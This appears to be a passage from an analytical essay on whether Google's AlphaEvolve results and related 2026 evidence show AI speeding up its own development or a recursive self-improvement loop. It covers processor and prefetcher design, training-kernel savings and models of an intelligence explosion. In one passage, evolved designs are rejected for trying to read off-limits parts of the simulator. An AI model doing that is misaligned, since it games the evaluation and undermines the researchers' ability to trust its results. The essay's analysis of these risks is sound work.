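Google's researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design parts of general-purpose processors. *ArchAgent* (2026) connects it to ChampSim, a program that simulates a processor running recorded workloads. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing what to discard when the processor's cache, its small store of recently used data, is full. On Google's multi-core workloads, the simulated processor completed over 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle with the best new rule than with the best previous one. On an older, heavily studied set of single-core programs, the gain was 0.9%.

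According to the May 2026 update, finding better cache rules took two days, compared with months of human effort. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) gives the search time as "within a month", so the two days may refer to only one of the results.

Slow tests limit this kind of search. A full simulation of a four-core processor can take more than a day per design. In October 2026, Google researchers introduced DuoDiscover, in which AI agents develop quick approximate tests alongside the designs. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* to design prefetchers, which guess what data a processor will need and fetch it early. In about 13 days, the agents screened roughly 19,800 designs with their own quick tests. Of these, 1,521 went on to a slower test that the researchers had fixed in advance, and 22 went on to the full simulation.

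The researchers had to choose the slower test carefully. Shortening the simulation of every workload kept eight published prefetchers in nearly the same order as in the full test, but using fewer workloads put the wrong prefetcher first. The researchers also hid the full test's scores from the agents and rejected designs that tried to read off-limits parts of the simulator.

The best evolved prefetcher completed 9.2% more instructions per cycle than the baseline of a 2026 prefetching championship. The winning human entry had gained 3.5% over the same baseline, so the evolved design was about 5.5% faster than the winner. Most of the workloads in the final test were not used in the search. With the processor's largest cache halved, the design still slightly outperformed the baseline with its full cache. When Kon and colleagues also halved the next cache level, the design fell 6.2% behind that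 baseline. All these figures come from simulation, and the team does not report building the prefetcher into a chip.

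## Whether this is AI improving its own infrastructure

Google's results could support three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that AI improved infrastructure that AI also uses. A stronger claim is that AI sped up the development of its own successor. The strongest is that recursive self-improvement is under way, a self-reinforcing loop in which each AI system helps build a better one.

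Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve accelerated the training of the language model "underpinning AlphaEvolve itself", so they clearly believe it helped build its successor. They are more cautious about describing a self-improvement loop, calling the gains so far "moderate" and saying that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

The argument for a loop has four premises:

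1. AI found the improvement.
2. The improvement frees resources for building AI.
3. Those resources produce better AI.
4. Better AI finds larger improvements.

If only the first three hold, AI has helped build its successor, but the gains need not grow from one generation to the next.

### Who found the improvements

AlphaEvolve wrote both the scheduling rule and the tiling heuristic for Gemini's training, and both beat what Google's engineers had in production. It is fair to credit AI with finding them, but people chose the problems, built the tests and decided what to deploy. The white paper's acknowledgements list five people as co-leading the scheduling work, three as making significant contributions and ten as giving advice or review. They don't show how much time each person spent, and some may have done very little.

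This human work could determine how fast a self-improvement loop runs. If every new problem needs a team to build a simulator and check the result, a faster search will not shorten that part of the job. Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

### What the savings free up

The Borg rule is based only on CPU and memory, while Gemini's training depends mainly on TPUs. Borg also runs almost everything else at Google, so the recovered capacity could just as well be running Google Docs or a cloud customer's software. Some of it probably helps AI development, since preparing data and testing code need ordinary processors too, but Google has not published how much. The 0.7% is therefore good evidence that AI made Google's data centres more efficient, but weak evidence that it sped up AI development.

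The tiling heuristic is much more directly connected, because it saves time on the chips that train Gemini. Novikov and colleagues do not say which Gemini models Google trained with it, or whether Google used the saving to train for longer or to finish sooner.

The white paper gives no dollar value for either saving, so any dollar figure needs another source. Multiplying Google's data centre spending by 0.7% would not produce a reliable one, because that spending covers buildings, networks and AI chips as well as ordinary machines, and the rule may not have saved 0.7% of all of them.

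### How much AI progress a 1% saving buys

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a useful yardstick. The computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. A 1% cut in training time lets the same chips do 1/0.99, or about 1.01 times, as much training. At fivefold annual growth, computing power increases by that much in

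365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 5 ≈ 2.3 days

The new heuristic therefore gave a one-time gain equal to a little over two days of growth in training compute, although every later training run that uses the kernel benefits from it.

A comparison with ordinary software progress gives a similar answer. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that better software doubles training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months. At that rate, software progress saves another 1% about every two days.

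Such a small saving would not noticeably change the resulting model. Bengio and colleagues explain that performance tends to improve by a predictable amount each time training compute grows tenfold. It would take about 230 savings of 1% to equal one tenfold increase.

A faster kernel may also leave an important bottleneck in place. Researchers need computing power to test new training methods, and these experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues point out that greater efficiency alone would not remove this constraint, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. They consider it an open question whether experiments have to grow this way.

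### Whether better AI finds larger improvements

The white paper includes one piece of evidence that stronger models help. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. In one of them, they replaced AlphaEvolve's usual mix of small and large language models with a single small one. This version was clearly worse at finding ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. Each version ran three times, so the difference is unlikely to be luck.

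The AlphaEvolve paper compares two language model setups on matrix multiplication only, and none of its ablations cover scheduling or the tiling heuristic. The paper also says that AlphaEvolve gets "increasingly better" as its language model improves, but a comparison of two setups cannot establish a trend.

A stronger model might not have found a much better Borg rule. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch did not benefit from larger models. FunSearch worked on single short functions like the Borg rule. AlphaEvolve gives its models much more context, which may help stronger ones do better, but nobody has published a test of this on scheduling.

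Google's work on the LLVM compiler provides mixed evidence. Gemini 3 Pro found an improvement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed, but the improvement was small, and the newer model needed the older one's best rule as a starting point.

The possible gain from each target is also limited. A scheduling rule cannot recover more capacity than was stranded, and the Gemini kernel originally accounted for only about 4 to 5% of training time. Better AI would therefore have to keep finding new targets, and someone or something would have to build an evaluator for each.

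The feedback from a small saving is weak as well. If cutting training time by 1% made the next version of AlphaEvolve 1% better at finding savings, the next saving would be 1.01%, and ten rounds would add up to about 10.5%, compared with 10% without feedback. For the feedback to be strong, each saving would have to improve the search by a much larger percentage than the saving itself.

Training the next language model on what AlphaEvolve finds could strengthen the effect by teaching the model itself to produce better ideas. Novikov and colleagues call this "a natural next step" but do not report having done it.

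### When a loop would speed up

Chan and colleagues analyse a more general version of the fourth premise. They ask what would happen if AI did all the work of AI research and development (R&D), with the supply of chips roughly fixed. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research effort. In their model,

growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ / *A*^β

λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find as the software gets better. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because better software supplies more or better automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays at the same rate if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger.

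The ratio λ/β therefore determines the outcome. Chan and colleagues take estimates of it from an earlier study of three areas of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, they calculate that each doubling of *A* would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

These numbers are very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for the ratio extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

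The calculation does not apply directly to AlphaEvolve, which automates only the search for better code. As long as people do a large part of the research, better AI does not increase total research effort in proportion, so a ratio slightly above 1 would not be enough for progress to accelerate.

### Many small gains and saved engineering time

Supporters of the loop argument can correctly reply that nobody expects a single kernel to transform AI research, and that many small gains add up. Fifty savings of 1% would cut training time by almost 40%, which is worth nearly four months of growth in compute. But the white paper reports one such saving, and a company would need about 69 every 4.5 months to match the usual pace of software progress.

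The engineering time saved may be worth more than the 1% of training time if skilled people are scarcer than chips. AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimizing the kernel from months to days, and Novikov and colleagues expect this to free engineers for harder problems. The benefit depends on the share of their time this kind of work used to take. If tuning kernels took up 3% of a team's time, automating all of it would free only 3%. Google has not published the real share.

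Newer estimates of saved labour cover a much wider range of work. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, cites two self-reported estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity: about fourfold for users of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and about twofold in a METR study. Both figures come with strong warnings in their original reports. A study described by Bengio and colleagues gives good reason for this caution. Experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 believed that AI had made them more productive, but it had slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

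The amount of code produced can also be a misleading measure of research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That would still be a large effect, but the increase in code doesn't mean that research also increased eightfold.

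AlphaEvolve improved a heuristic that experts had written for Gemini's training, and Google put the new version into production, whereas METR warns that AI agents might solve textbook problems in AI training without being able to improve the highly optimized methods that leading companies use. Unlike much of the other evidence, this result directly supports the claim that AI can contribute to real AI development, though the contribution was small.

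### How other researchers cite the work

The *International AI Safety Report*, which has advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, is an influential source on this subject. In the 2026 edition's section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite the AlphaEvolve white paper (reference 31) for systems that have discovered algorithms "more efficient than long-standing human-designed methods". This description fits AlphaEvolve's mathematical results at least as well as its work on Google's infrastructure.

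They add that such advances often depend less on the power of the latest models than on fitting them into a suitable system. This describes AlphaEvolve reasonably well, since its results depend heavily on its evaluator and database. It also counts somewhat against the fourth premise, because a better model alone may not bring a much larger improvement.

The other citation is in the section on capabilities by 2030, which sets out four scenarios developed with the OECD. In the "Progress accelerates" scenario, AI coding assistants make "increasingly substantial contributions" to AI development. Bengio and colleagues cite the white paper and one other source for this part of the scenario. They treat all four scenarios as plausible, including one in which progress stalls, so the citation does not mean that they think a loop has begun.

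Neither passage includes the 0.7% figure. Bengio and colleagues also warn, in the section with the scenarios, that researchers have very little evidence about how feedback loops behave when AI automates AI research. It is unclear how much human oversight the process will need, and whether slow, large-scale experiments will limit any acceleration.

An earlier update in the series, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* (October 2025), does not mention the 0.7% either. It names AlphaEvolve once, as an example of how researchers use AI to optimize algorithms, and describes AI systems as complementing human researchers rather than replacing them.

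Chan, of the research organization GovAI, and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve in a narrower argument about training time. The largest training runs can take three months or more, which could slow a loop of AI improving AI even if AI did all the research. More efficient training would let a system reach a given level of ability with less training. They cite the white paper as an example of such gains but say it is unclear how far this approach can go. The kernel result supports this use, since it shows a real saving in training time but gives little evidence of how many more can be found.

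### Evidence from 2026

By autumn 2026, there was much stronger evidence than AlphaEvolve that AI speeds up the development of its successors. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own figures, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the paper. Even so, the figures cover a broad range of daily work, while AlphaEvolve only works on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically.

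Chan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the productivity gains were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, their term for AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They think newer systems are probably getting close.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower values mean better predictions. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

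A self-reinforcing loop would produce an acceleration, but other causes could too. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposed a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. Two years of human research and a backlog of unused computing power could then have taken effect at nearly the same time. The commenter does not claim to know that this is right, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one is found. It is plausible, and the faster trend covers less than a year, which makes it hard to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

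Predicting text is also only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. In April, Epoch AI looked at four broader measures in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method of this kind can speed up progress whether people or AI systems develop it, so the trend alone cannot show how much AI contributed.
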